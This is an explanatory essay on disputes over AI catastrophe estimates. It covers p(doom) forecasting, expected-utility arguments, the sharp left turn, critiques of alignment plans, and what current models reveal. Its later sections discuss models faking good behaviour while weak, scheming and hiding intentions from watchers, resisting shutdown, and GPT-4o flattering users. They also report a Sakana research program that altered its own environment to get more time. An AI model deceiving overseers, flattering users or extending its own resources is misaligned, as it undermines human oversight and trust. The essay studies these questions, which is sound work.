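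Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record in other areas would make an estimate of AI catastrophe credible. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it because of the election forecasts. It is also very hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event is better than one who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent.

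This calculation matters for the dispute between 1 percent and one in a million, but it has little bearing on pessimists who are nearly certain. Exaggerated high estimates are easy to spot when there are similar cases to check. If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 95 percent chance each and four fail to happen, the estimates were probably too high, since accurate ones would miss that often only about one time in a thousand. A 95 percent estimate of doom can't be checked this way because there is only one world. The lack of similar cases therefore counts against the high estimates just as much as the low ones.

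Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates might be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment to AI safety. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictive policies, but that is not evidence about how large the risk is.

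### What forecasters say in reply

Forecasters answer that people who refuse to give numbers still have estimates, and express them in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have also come close to giving a number. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015 percent.

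Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. On Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 45 percent in late January. It jumped to 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. During those weeks, newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. But this question had a deadline and a clear answer, while a forecast of extinction that came true could not be scored because no one would be alive to do it.

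Both sides accept forecasts about nearer events, such as when AI will reach some level of skill. They disagree about whether accuracy on those forecasts is a reason to trust someone's forecast of extinction. Forecasters think it is some reason, since a person who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably has a poor understanding of where it is going. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction is too different from those nearer events for accuracy on them to carry over.

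The theory behind personal probabilities does not settle whether people should state a number. Its theorems show that anyone whose choices fit no consistent set of probabilities and values will sometimes defeat their own purposes. But Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* points out that the theorems only require people to act as if they had probabilities, without writing them down. They also require very little of the probabilities beyond consistency, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* stresses that perfectly consistent beliefs can still be wrong about the world.

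Yudkowsky can refuse to state a number without being irrational, but his refusal makes his forecast harder for others to judge. Someone who says doom is "almost certain" can say, after ten years without it, that he never named a date or a degree of confidence. Yet "almost certain" has the same effect on an audience as 95 percent. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread, who thinks he is overconfident about AI takeover, said it would be crazy to talk about the risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. The writer who posted the thread prefers a compromise in which people give a range no narrower than they can defend, and separate the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon from the overall risk.

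### When 95 percent calls for something that 50 does not

For many decisions the exact number hardly matters. Consider a choice between building superintelligence now and a lasting halt that costs nothing. Let p be the chance of doom if somebody builds it, B how much better than a halt a good outcome would be, and L how much worse doom would be. Building is worth the risk only if

p < B / (B + L)

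People should refuse to build advanced AI if the probability of doom is above a certain limit, which depends on how bad doom would be compared with how good success would be. If doom would be as bad as success would be good, the limit is 50 percent. If it would be nine times as bad, the limit is 10 percent. Most people would consider doom much worse than success would be good, so they should refuse at 50 percent just as firmly as at 95. The limit is between 50 and 95 percent only for someone who values success more than survival. If they value it four times as much, for instance, the limit is 80 percent. A real halt would also have costs, which raise the limit.

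The difference matters more to someone deciding how to spend limited money or effort. Suppose a philanthropist can fund either alignment research that would halve the odds of doom or a political campaign with a 30 percent chance of winning a permanent halt that removes the risk.

| Chance of doom if she does neither | Points removed by research | Points removed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 3 |
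| 50% | 16.7 | 15 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 28.5 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that research would halve the odds of doom and that a campaign would have a 30 percent chance of preventing it. If doom is 50 percent likely, research reduces the risk slightly more than the campaign does. Above about 57 percent, the campaign reduces it more. At 95 percent, the campaign reduces it more than six times as much, because halving odds of 19:1 still leaves doom more than 90 percent likely. If the campaign had only a 5 percent chance of success, it would barely beat research even at 95 percent.

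Alignment research and a ban on AI also complement each other. The Bulldog worried that readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would conclude they should try to ban AI because everything else is futile. Harms answered that he does alignment research for a living and that MIRI wants a ban largely to give that research time to catch up.

A high enough estimate can justify measures that would otherwise be reckless. For example, someone who puts doom at 95 percent should accept a way of enforcing a halt that carries a 60 percent chance of an equally bad war, if there is nothing better, while someone who puts doom at 50 percent should not. This is a strong reason to ask how confident the pessimists actually are, and to want good evidence for that confidence, before supporting such measures.

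The figure matters to AI companies as well. The head of a careful company might believe that a superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance of causing doom if her own staff built it, and a 95 percent chance if a careless rival did. If she is sure that one of them will build it, winning the race nearly halves the risk. If she thinks the figure is 95 percent whoever builds it, winning does not reduce the risk, and her best chance of surviving is to get everyone to stop.

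## Rejecting alignment plans on theory, without finding the flaw

Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 percent likely no matter who builds superintelligence has to expect almost every alignment plan to fail, including plans nobody has written yet. They cannot have found the flaw in each one, so they need a general reason to expect flaws. The usual comparison is with a physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design.

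### How a physicist can reject a machine unseen

Suppose an inventor has drawings of a wheel, with forty weights and many levers, that is meant to turn a millstone forever without fuel. A physicist can say it will not work before she looks at the drawings. Grinding flour uses energy, and energy does not appear from nowhere, so the wheel must stop. She does not need to find the mistake in the drawings to know this.

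Some laws also say how much is possible. A heat engine turns heat into motion, and the largest share of the heat it can convert is

1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine running between 600 and 300 degrees on that scale can convert at most half. If somebody demonstrated one that seemed to convert 70 percent, the sensible guess would be that it had a hidden supply of energy. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation with Ngo used this example, but wrote "engine" where he should have written "heat engine", and another reader corrected him. The correction matters. An electric motor can convert more than 90 percent of the energy it takes in, and it breaks no law because it is not a heat engine.

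Rejecting a proposal unseen is therefore valid if the law is well confirmed and covers the thing in question, and the proposal claims something the law forbids.

Good scientists have been wrong when they rejected a conclusion on theory without finding the flaw in it. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the physics of cooling to argue that the Earth was much younger than geologists thought, and his last estimate was 20 to 40 million years. His argument did not depend on finding errors in their study of rocks. His equations were correct, but he assumed that the Earth loses heat the way a solid metal ball does. The hot rock inside it slowly churns, and the planet is about 4.5 billion years old.

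A critic can also misread what a proposal claims. In the 1760s James Cox, a London jeweller, built a clock that he advertised as a perpetual motion machine. It needed no winding because changes in air pressure drove it. Anyone who dismissed the clock because perpetual motion is impossible would have rejected a machine that obeyed the laws of physics.

### Yudkowsky's law about planners

The law Yudkowsky has in mind is that any system able to achieve difficult outcomes is in effect a planner, whatever its makers call it. Very few courses of action lead to a working fusion plant or a cure for a new disease, so a system that reliably finds them must be choosing actions by their consequences. The same ability would let it find ways around a person with an off switch if the switch were in the way. On this view, a system can't be useful in this way without also being dangerous, just as a millstone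 can't keep turning without fuel.

The technical version is expected utility theory. It describes an agent that scores each possible action by

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × how much the agent wants it)

and picks the action with the highest score. Several theorems support the idea that a competent agent will behave like this, and they rely on showing how other agents lose out. Suppose Carol prefers an apple to a banana, a cherry to an apple, and a banana to a cherry, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. Starting with a banana, she pays for an apple, then for a cherry, then for a banana. She has the same fruit as before and three pence less, and a trader can do this to her all day. Philosophers call it a money pump. Yudkowsky told Ngo that to grasp the theory he might need to take agents who seem to violate it and work out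 how to pump money from them, a few dozen times.

Ngo asked about people who turn down money out of a sense of honour, and about the instinct not to kill. People who act on such motives don't usually see themselves as steering towards an outcome. Yudkowsky answered that they are planning without noticing it. Similarly, you can use 2 + 2 = 4 to count sheep correctly without knowing why it is true. So an AI could be a planner in his sense even if its developers never gave it a goal and it never wrote one down.

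### The sharp left turn

A planner with good goals would be no threat, so the pessimists also need a reason to expect bad ones. In the 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment, meaning that they carry over better to situations unlike those in training. He expects an AI's abilities to begin working across many fields at once at some point, while whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over in the same way. He calls this the sharp left turn and thinks every workable alignment plan will probably have to deal with it.

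Experience of the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad goals. A bridge will fall down if its engineer gets the physics wrong, but not because she designed it for a wicked purpose. An AI that learns from the world will therefore keep getting better at achieving things, but nothing in the world will push it towards the things people want.

His main example is humanity. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but once they were clever enough, they invented birth control. Much of what people can do now also comes from books and culture, which grew too fast for evolution to shape. An AI might likewise gain most of its abilities from its own thinking and note-taking, outside the training in which its developers could correct it.

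The comparison between evolution and AI training has weaknesses. Nothing in evolution was aimed at making people care about their genes, whereas developers can look for bad goals and train against them. For this reason, the comparison does not persuade Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that a sharp left turn is very likely. Another reader pointed out that people still do much of what their ancestors did, such as telling stories, making friends and enjoying food. Human motives have generalized fairly well if they are judged by how people's ancestors behaved instead of by how many genes people pass on. Developers choose the behaviour they train on, so this may be the fairer standard.

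### Three verdicts

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) went through more than a dozen approaches and asked whether each would survive the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the entries as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. He admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of the researchers and had checked few of the entries with them.

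Soares rejects Truthful AI, a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, in an imagined dialogue. The imagined Cotton-Barratt suggests training AI to be truthful and then asking it whether it is plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to put truthfulness into an AI so that it stays there. He compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. That should be easier, because diamond is only an arrangement of carbon atoms, while truthfulness depends on what the listener believes and which phrasings count as manipulation. He concludes that since nobody can aim a very capable AI at diamond, the proposal amounts to wishing that someone had already solved the problem.

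The real Cotton-Barratt replied that Truthful AI had never been an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. Soares was right about the plan he rejected, but Cotton-Barratt did not hold that plan. Cotton-Barratt wanted truthfulness standards to leave society better placed to handle problems like alignment, and hoped the work would attract talented people who were not yet thinking about it. He said Soares could berate him for working on something else, but not for missing the point. He liked the essay on the sharp left turn, though he still wanted to know what would count as one and whether it would happen.

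A harder case is eliciting latent knowledge, a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. While developers train an AI, they also train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that people can judge what its actions would lead to. Soares objects that the AI's new abilities might not come from training, so developers could not easily correct the AI during training. He also argues that the AI's ideas might suddenly become too strange for the second system to read, much as a scanner built for studying apes would be little help in studying a person thinking about topology. To keep up, the second system would also have to be extremely capable, and people would then need a reason to trust its reports.

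This last point is the strongest part of the verdict, since it applies to any plan that uses one AI to watch another, whatever the plan's details. Christiano did not accept that it settled the matter. He said he would agree with Soares if people had examined many plausible approaches, seen each one fail, and then used "sharp left turn" to name what the failures had in common, but he did not think this had happened. Soares's sense of where the difficulty lay had not yet been tested much against experiments or formal reasoning, and Christiano guessed that it was too imprecise to guide research. Christiano's own centre writes down a specific algorithm and looks for a specific case in which it does the wrong thing. Someone else familiar with the project added that the project had never relied on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know.

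Soares's verdict on Eric Drexler's AI services is the closest to the physicist's. Drexler proposes dividing AI into specialised systems, each useful for part of a problem and none with its own goals about the future. Soares expects that either the separate systems will be too weak to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky's law implies this, even for designs nobody has drawn up. But Soares gives no formula, like the one for heat engines, to measure how much planning a task needs. Without one, it is hard to say whether narrow systems could, for example, design vaccines or defend computer networks well enough to make the world much safer. One reader also complained that people at MIRI kept misrepresenting Drexler's ideas.

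### A law or a tendency

Shah's reply was the most useful for locating the disagreement. He said the argument for the sharp left turn seemed to assume that highly capable minds have roughly one natural structure, which almost anything capable will end up with. His own approach is to give the people overseeing an AI as much power as possible to detect problems in its reasoning and results, and he agreed that this would probably not help much if the assumption were true. But if capable minds can have many structures and the dangerous one is merely the default, stronger oversight during training might produce a different one.

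Bensinger's premises describe strong defaults, which effort can sometimes overcome. Water flows downhill by default, for example, but people pump it uphill every day. To reject a plan without examining it, a pessimist needs something closer to a law of nature, which no design can get around, or at least evidence that the plan's method is too weak to overcome the default.

Soares's tally suggests that he does not think theory rules out success. He counted nine or more approaches that assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. He counted about three, all supported by MIRI, that addressed part of it, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded wildly. One of these was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world determines which concepts are useful, so that people might learn to read an alien mind. Soares expected it to fail, but praised it for aiming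 at the right problem. He said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans of this kind, he would start to think the odds were in humanity's favour.

That makes sense if each plan has a small chance of working. It would be a strange thing to say about perpetual motion, because a hundred impossible machines have no better chance than one. If each plan has a 2 percent chance and the plans are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 6 percent with three plans and 87 percent with a hundred. Soares wrote that he thought the problem was "normally hard" and that he was pessimistic because so few people were working on it. Many of his verdicts are complaints that a plan leaves something out. That is a fair criticism, but the plan's author or somebody else can answer it by adding the missing part.

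### What has the theory predicted?

Ngo asked Yudkowsky why he should trust the underlying theory, and how much its successes in economics counted in its favour. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because natural selection had shaped "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon.

Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had already predicted the same things for shallower reasons. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, the study of how evolution shaped the mind, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. An objector can say that everybody already knew that. But Yudkowsky said that if evolution had not shaped our minds, animals would have no reason to want sex instead of, for example, wanting to roll down hills.

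Ngo answered that a theory making such strong claims about things nobody can check yet should also yield new predictions that we can check. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, as many have done with evolutionary psychology, and that making predictions in advance is about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone had already seen both. He argued that anyone who refused to reason from them would be relying on some other theory without admitting it.

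Yudkowsky is right that an old fact can be strong evidence, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on when an observation was made. But Ngo has reason to ask for predictions, because someone who already knows the fact can easily and unintentionally bias their estimate of how likely the theory makes it. If they would have explained the opposite fact just as readily, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fact doesn't support the theory. When Ngo pressed for predictions, Yudkowsky offered that people want some things more than others and do what they expect will get them those things. Nearly every theory of the mind implies this too, so it hardly favours his.

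The Apollo programme is better evidence, but mostly for the claim that minds shaped for one environment can do astonishing things in another. It gives much less support to the claim that such minds are dangerous to whoever is in charge of them. Around 400,000 people worked on Apollo and achieved a very hard goal, but NASA still accepted its shutdown and cancelled the last missions when the US government cut the budget in 1970. Yudkowsky could reply that NASA was not smarter than the government and could not have resisted, and that its staff had ordinary human goals. That is reasonable, but the danger then depends on what an AI would want and how far it would surpass us, and Apollo is not evidence about either. One of Ngo and Yudkowsky's readers made the related point that some people care more about helping or respecting someone than about any particular outcome, which suggests that being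 helpful might be a natural way for a mind to work.

The argument then turned to which theories produce predictions. Ngo thought probability theory did, and cited the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the average of many independent quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a prediction of that theory, such as the rules for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought that was too easy, and Ngo also found it unsatisfying. A reader later suggested the successes of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its expected reward and so applies the theory fairly directly. Ngo said he would need to think about it much more. The suggestion is a good one because it shows that systems which maximise something can become very capable, though it doesn't show that every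 capable system must maximise something.

### Yudkowsky's own limit

Yudkowsky did not claim a physicist's certainty that alignment plans would fail. He told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, they would not be having the debate, and he would just say, "Oh, that's a perpetual motion machine. You can't build one of those. Sorry." He said he would be very confident if he had a detailed formal theory that had made detailed, correct predictions. Without one, he said how things looked to him and added that people "can be on the lookout for a miracle too".

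He compared his position to being lost in a forest. A lost person has to work out which way is north even without a tested theory of forests, but shouldn't walk that way as confidently as if they had a map. He also noted that good political forecasters do well on murky questions without a clearly stated theory.

This is a sensible way to act, and it weakens the comparison with perpetual motion. A physicist can ignore the next inventor of a perpetual motion machine, but someone with only a good guess about which way is north should listen when another walker reports seeing a road. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about what different kinds of observation allow a person to conclude, and that this might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated and Ngo's were not. Ngo later gave Soares's view of the problem a probability of roughly 20 percent. He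 also pointed out that the most surprising solutions are by definition ones nobody has considered yet.

### Predictions about bacteria

In the comments on the conversation, Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. He applied the theory to bacteria, which need several chemical resources and can often convert one into another. Without having seen any experiments on this, he predicted that at any moment a biologist could assign each resource a value such that the cell shuts down every reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

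To see what it rules out, suppose a cell can turn A into B using one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and can turn B back into A without using any. Let A be worth 5 and a unit of ATP be worth 1. The value of B depends on how much B is present.

| Value of B | A + ATP → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (scarce) | Runs | Shut down |
| 5.5 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 4 (plentiful) | Shut down | Runs |

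The first reaction runs only if B is worth at least 6, and the second only if B is worth at most 5. No set of values could describe a bacterium that ran both at once. It would be making the same mistake as the fruit swapper, turning A into B and back again and burning energy each time.

Wentworth allowed for exceptions. For instance, cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly, and his simple version of the theory gives no value to speed. Another reader worried that such exceptions could excuse any failure of the theory. Wentworth answered that each failure leads to a further prediction, that biologists who investigate the apparent waste will find it does something useful. If they found no use for it, that would count very heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful and said that collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to make progress.

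It is a good test of whether natural selection makes living things use resources efficiently, but passing it perfectly would not make a bacterium a planner, or a danger to anyone who wanted to switch it off. Wentworth himself separates the two ideas, since a system can have consistent values without planning, and a planner with plenty of resources can reach its goal wastefully. He also said he knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky means by planning, the idea the pessimists' case depends on.

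### What the theorems leave open

The theorems about money pumps do not close the gap, partly because they assume an agent can rank any two options. Suppose Dan can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, whether or not the Paris job pays a bonus. He does prefer Paris with the bonus to Paris without it. If he starts with the better Paris job, he might swap it for Rome and then swap Rome for the worse Paris job, losing the bonus for nothing. He can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option he has already given up. He then loses nothing, even though no single scale of value describes his preferences. An AI might likewise be unable to rank some outcomes, such as being switched off and being left on.

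If a utility function can cover anything, every system can be described as maximising one. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. The theory is then compatible with any behaviour. To conclude from it that AI is dangerous, pessimists must also assume that the AI's goals will concern the state of the world well into the future and will be hard to satisfy. Those assumptions may well be true of useful systems, since people want AI to do things in the world, but they are claims about how AI will turn out, and the theorems do not prove them.

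Yudkowsky thought Ngo was judging the theory by the wrong standard. He argued that a theory of gravity makes claims about the world and should predict the movements of planets, whereas probability and calculus are tools for reasoning, which we don't judge by their predictions. He thought we should instead ask how we know that some real thing resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough for anything to resemble it. He pointed out that we can say money flows and economies are turbulent, but that doesn't make fluid dynamics a theory of the economy. He suspected that expected utility, outside the narrow settings where it is well defined, might be a suggestive analogy of the same sort, though he thought there was something very important in it.

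### How the three conditions apply

The mathematics of expected utility is as secure as any other mathematics. But the pessimists also need evidence that systems able to do very hard things are always planners of the dangerous kind, and Yudkowsky counts two major examples. That is enough to take the claim seriously, though it is far less evidence than we have for the conservation of energy.

The theory may also not cover the AI that people will actually build. Ngo gave an example from Yudkowsky's own work. Yudkowsky had argued that AI could gain enormous power by improving itself. Then deep learning, which trains large networks with huge amounts of computing power, produced striking gains without self-improvement. Yudkowsky said he had claimed only that self-improvement would take AI far beyond a level it had already reached, and that his arguments had concerned a different subject from the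 one that mattered first. Ngo replied that any forecast from a theory depends on the unstated premise that nothing else will come along and make the theory much less relevant. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age needed the same premise. Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo and said people should learn to state it.

One reader objected that anyone who doubts the theory applies to AI should have to name a specific difference and show why it matters. Ngo answered that by this rule he would also have to accept grand theories linking AI to capitalism or cultural evolution until he had refuted each one. Both have a point, but near-certainty needs more support than doubt, and a doubter can reasonably give the theory a 20 percent chance without having a rival theory.

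Few of the plans in Soares's survey meet the remaining condition, that the plan claims something forbidden. Drexler's comes closest, since he hopes for very useful systems that do no dangerous planning. Most of the others accept that AI will plan, and try to influence what it plans for or to watch it while it plans. Yudkowsky's law does not forbid either. Michael Cohen, who commented on Soares's survey, said he had designed an agent and proved that, with one setting high enough, it would not try to kill everyone but would eventually at least match human intelligence. He conceded that nobody could run it in its current form, that it might need an enormously long training period, and that the proof relied on a strong assumption about what the agent can represent. If the proof is sound, no general law makes safety and human-level ability incompatible, though the proof doesn't show that anyone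 can combine them in a practical system or beyond the human level.

Another reader suggested that the pessimists could copy a method mathematicians use to reject attempted proofs without finding the mistake. The unsolved problem P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of argument can never settle it, so they can dismiss any new attempt that uses one, and anyone who doubts them can check the proof that such arguments can't work. If Yudkowsky and Soares could describe just as precisely the kind of alignment plan that cannot work, other people could test the description and apply it themselves. Yudkowsky said that explaining when to trust ideas like his would take a series of essays, which he did not have time to write.

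## How much the behaviour of today's models should count

Yudkowsky told Ngo that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings. But AI models now hold conversations, write software and run experiments, and most of the time they do roughly what people ask. Critics consider this behaviour much better evidence than anything about our ancestors, because it concerns the technology itself. Pessimists who are nearly certain of catastrophe think people can learn very little from it about how a superintelligence would behave.

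### Friendly because they are weak

An AI that cannot take over the world has no chance to show whether it would. A cashier who would empty the till if he were sure of getting away with it still gives correct change while the manager stands beside him. An honest cashier would do the same, so the manager learns very little about the cashier's honesty from a month of correct change.

Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models look friendly mostly "because they are too weak and powerless to do real harm". He considers this his main disagreement with the Bulldog, who thinks models like Claude are aligned now and the danger lies in future ones. Harms also denies that the models have been especially friendly. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users because its training rewarded human approval, and he counts Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney and xAI's Grok as antisocial. When the two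 men talked, the Bulldog partly conceded the point, saying it was less that the models were nice than that they lacked agency, the tendency to pursue goals.

If today's models behave well because they lack agency, the good behaviour may not last as companies build models that work for longer without supervision. Soares made a similar point about obedience in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that making a system "deferential all the way down" would take a mastery of its inner workings that nobody is close to having. He also doubted that a capable system built from many weak, deferential ones would inherit their deference. Carlsmith replied that a perfect butler makes plans and understands the world, yet still defers. So ability and deference can go together, but the example doesn't show that developers know how to combine them.

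One problem with the cashier comparison is that a weak AI, unlike the cashier, might not know it is being watched or be able to hide its intentions. The Bulldog argued that if today's training led to catastrophic misalignment by default, models would already be seriously considering a takeover in their chain of thought, the reasoning many of them write out before answering.

Harms did not think this was obvious. In his view, a model would write thoughts of takeover only if they had been useful in training, where they could not have led to anything, or if it understood its situation well enough to come up with the idea. He thought current models mostly attended to whatever the user had just typed. He did expect small-scale versions, such as attempts to gain resources or avoid being switched off, and cited a research program from the company Sakana that altered its own environment to get more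 time to work. He also expected the first real thoughts of takeover to sound kind, for example a plan to reach more people and help them all.

On this account, the most useful evidence would come from a middle period, when a misaligned model can scheme but can't yet hide it. Good behaviour is weaker evidence before then, because models are too simple to scheme, and afterwards, because they could be faking it. The optimists' evidence is much stronger if the models of 2026 are in the middle period.

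### The evolution analogy

Because pessimists put so little weight on today's models, they rely heavily on the older example of evolution and birth control. Natural selection gave our ancestors drives that usually led to children, such as a liking for sex, but people now satisfy those drives while using contraception. Pessimists argue that AI training similarly rewards outward behaviour, and that the drives it creates may lead to different behaviour once the AI is powerful.

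The Bulldog asked what in an AI corresponds to humans liking sex. Harms listed being polite, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, getting people to hit the like button and ending replies with a question. These behaviours are associated with good results in training, but each would be a bad ultimate aim for a superintelligence. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the same point without the evolution analogy. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer machine.

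As the barn example shows, many different drives can lead to the same good result. Developers can rule some out by changing the task. If they ask for a blue barn in the dark with nobody around, a machine that likes bright colours or approving looks will do worse. The Bulldog made the related argument that developers, unlike evolution, can train for situations that have not come up yet.

Harms agrees that this difference is real and gives some hope, but doubts that developers have enough foresight. He imagines a digital copy of a person's mind that edits itself to want only to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a model's training covers how to treat such a being, just as almost nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

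The Bulldog later explained that he was thinking of something like selective breeding, where people check the results as they go. This is a closer and more hopeful comparison than natural evolution. Breeders produced dogs that mostly get on well with people long before anyone understood genetics, though they never had to manage dogs smarter than themselves.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the analogy should compare AI training to a person growing up, not to evolution. In his view, evolution designed the brain's method of learning, and a person's experiences are the training data. Most children do come to care about other people. One critic answered that both processes count as training, since genes and experience each shape what a person wants. According to a reader's summary under *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also argues that improvements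 in AI's abilities have usually worked well with existing alignment methods. He expects this to continue, while Soares expects the opposite from a sharp left turn.

In a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, Pope and Nora Belrose added that developers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do to a brain. Pessimists reply that developers can read the numbers without understanding them. Harms mentions a betting market that gave only a 21 percent chance that anyone would fully explain by 2028 how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, works. But training does not need that understanding, since it automatically adjusts whichever numbers contributed to a bad answer. However, a person or an automatic test first has to identify the answer as bad.

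Soares had argued that a system able to design a working machine must in some sense be planning. Carlsmith replied that evolution has produced elaborate, useful behaviour that never turns into general planning. Squirrels, for example, store nuts for the winter without taking other steps that would help them survive it, though he admitted he didn't know the science of squirrels. Soares agreed that if somebody could build world-saving technology in such a narrow way, it would be the best way known to save the world, but he did not expect it to be feasible.

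Even an exact analogy would be only one case. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to judge how much a few cases can support. It is meant for someone who starts with no idea how often a process fails. After f failures in n tries, the chance that the next try fails is

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one failure in one try gives about a 67 percent chance that the next try fails, and it takes eight failures in a row to reach 90 percent. To get above 90 percent from evolution's single failure, pessimists need an explanation of that failure that also applies to AI developers. Part of the explanation is that evolution had no foresight, but AI developers do.

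### What a good record is worth

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much good behaviour should change a pessimist's mind. The numbers here are invented. Call a world "hard" if alignment is so difficult that doom follows, and "easy" if it is not. A pessimist who puts doom at 95 percent has odds of 19:1 in favour of a hard world. Developers then run an important test and the model behaves well. If good behaviour had an 80 percent chance in a hard world and a 90 percent chance in an easy one, the new odds are

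19 × (0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 16.9

which is about 94 percent. The table also shows what happens if good behaviour had only a 30 percent chance in a hard world, and what a bad result would do in each case.

| Chance of good behaviour in a hard world | In an easy world | Estimate after good behaviour | Estimate after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 30% | 90% | 86% | 99% |

The dispute is over which row is closer to the truth. The cashier comparison supports the first row, because a weak AI would behave well in either world. The Bulldog argues from the chain of thought that a misaligned model should have given itself away by now, which supports the second. Even in the second row, the pessimist is still at 86 percent, so a single good result could not make them an optimist.

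A large number of good results could substantially lower a pessimist's probability of catastrophe, if the results were independent. Ten independent results like the one in the first row would lower it from 95 percent to about 85. But a million polite conversations with one model are not independent, because the same training shaped all of them. Results from models that differ in company, training method and level of ability would be much more informative.

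### What language models know about human values

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already shown part of the pessimists' case to be wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he separates three things an AI might do: understand what people value; tell people openly and reliably which outcomes are good, so that they could use its judgments as a target for another system; and care about bringing those outcomes about.

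Barnett accepts that MIRI expected AI to understand human values, but claims it thought that getting a usable description of them out of a machine would be hard, as well as making a machine care about them. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but does not specify that she should be alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. But GPT-4, the leading model when Barnett wrote, usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that it was proving easier than MIRI had suggested to describe human values to a machine about as well as an ordinary person could.

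As Barnett summarises it, MIRI answers that understanding was never the main difficulty. Soares has long said that aiming a powerful mind at any goal at all is most of the problem, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part. There is some evidence for both sides. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out its makers' goals would not necessarily pursue them. But Soares had also written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

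How far pessimists should revise their estimates depends on how hard they thought it was to describe human values to an AI, and how hard to make it care about them. Take a pessimist who gave humanity a 2.5 percent chance of solving both problems in time. She might have given 50 percent to the first and then 5 percent to the second. If language models have completely solved the first, her estimate of survival rises to 5 percent. If she had instead given 10 percent to the first and 25 percent to the second, it rises to 25 percent. MIRI's claim that caring was always the hard part therefore also supports keeping its estimate of catastrophe high, which is a good reason to check the claim against what its staff wrote at the time. Barnett says he is not arguing that alignment is easy, because the problem of making an AI care remains open.

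Defenders of MIRI also doubt that the first problem is solved. A model's answers to moral questions are only a stand-in for human values. A superintelligence that searched for plans the model would approve of might find bad ones that fooled it. Barnett's standard was that a model should judge as well as an ordinary person, which may not be enough when something much cleverer is looking for the model's mistakes.

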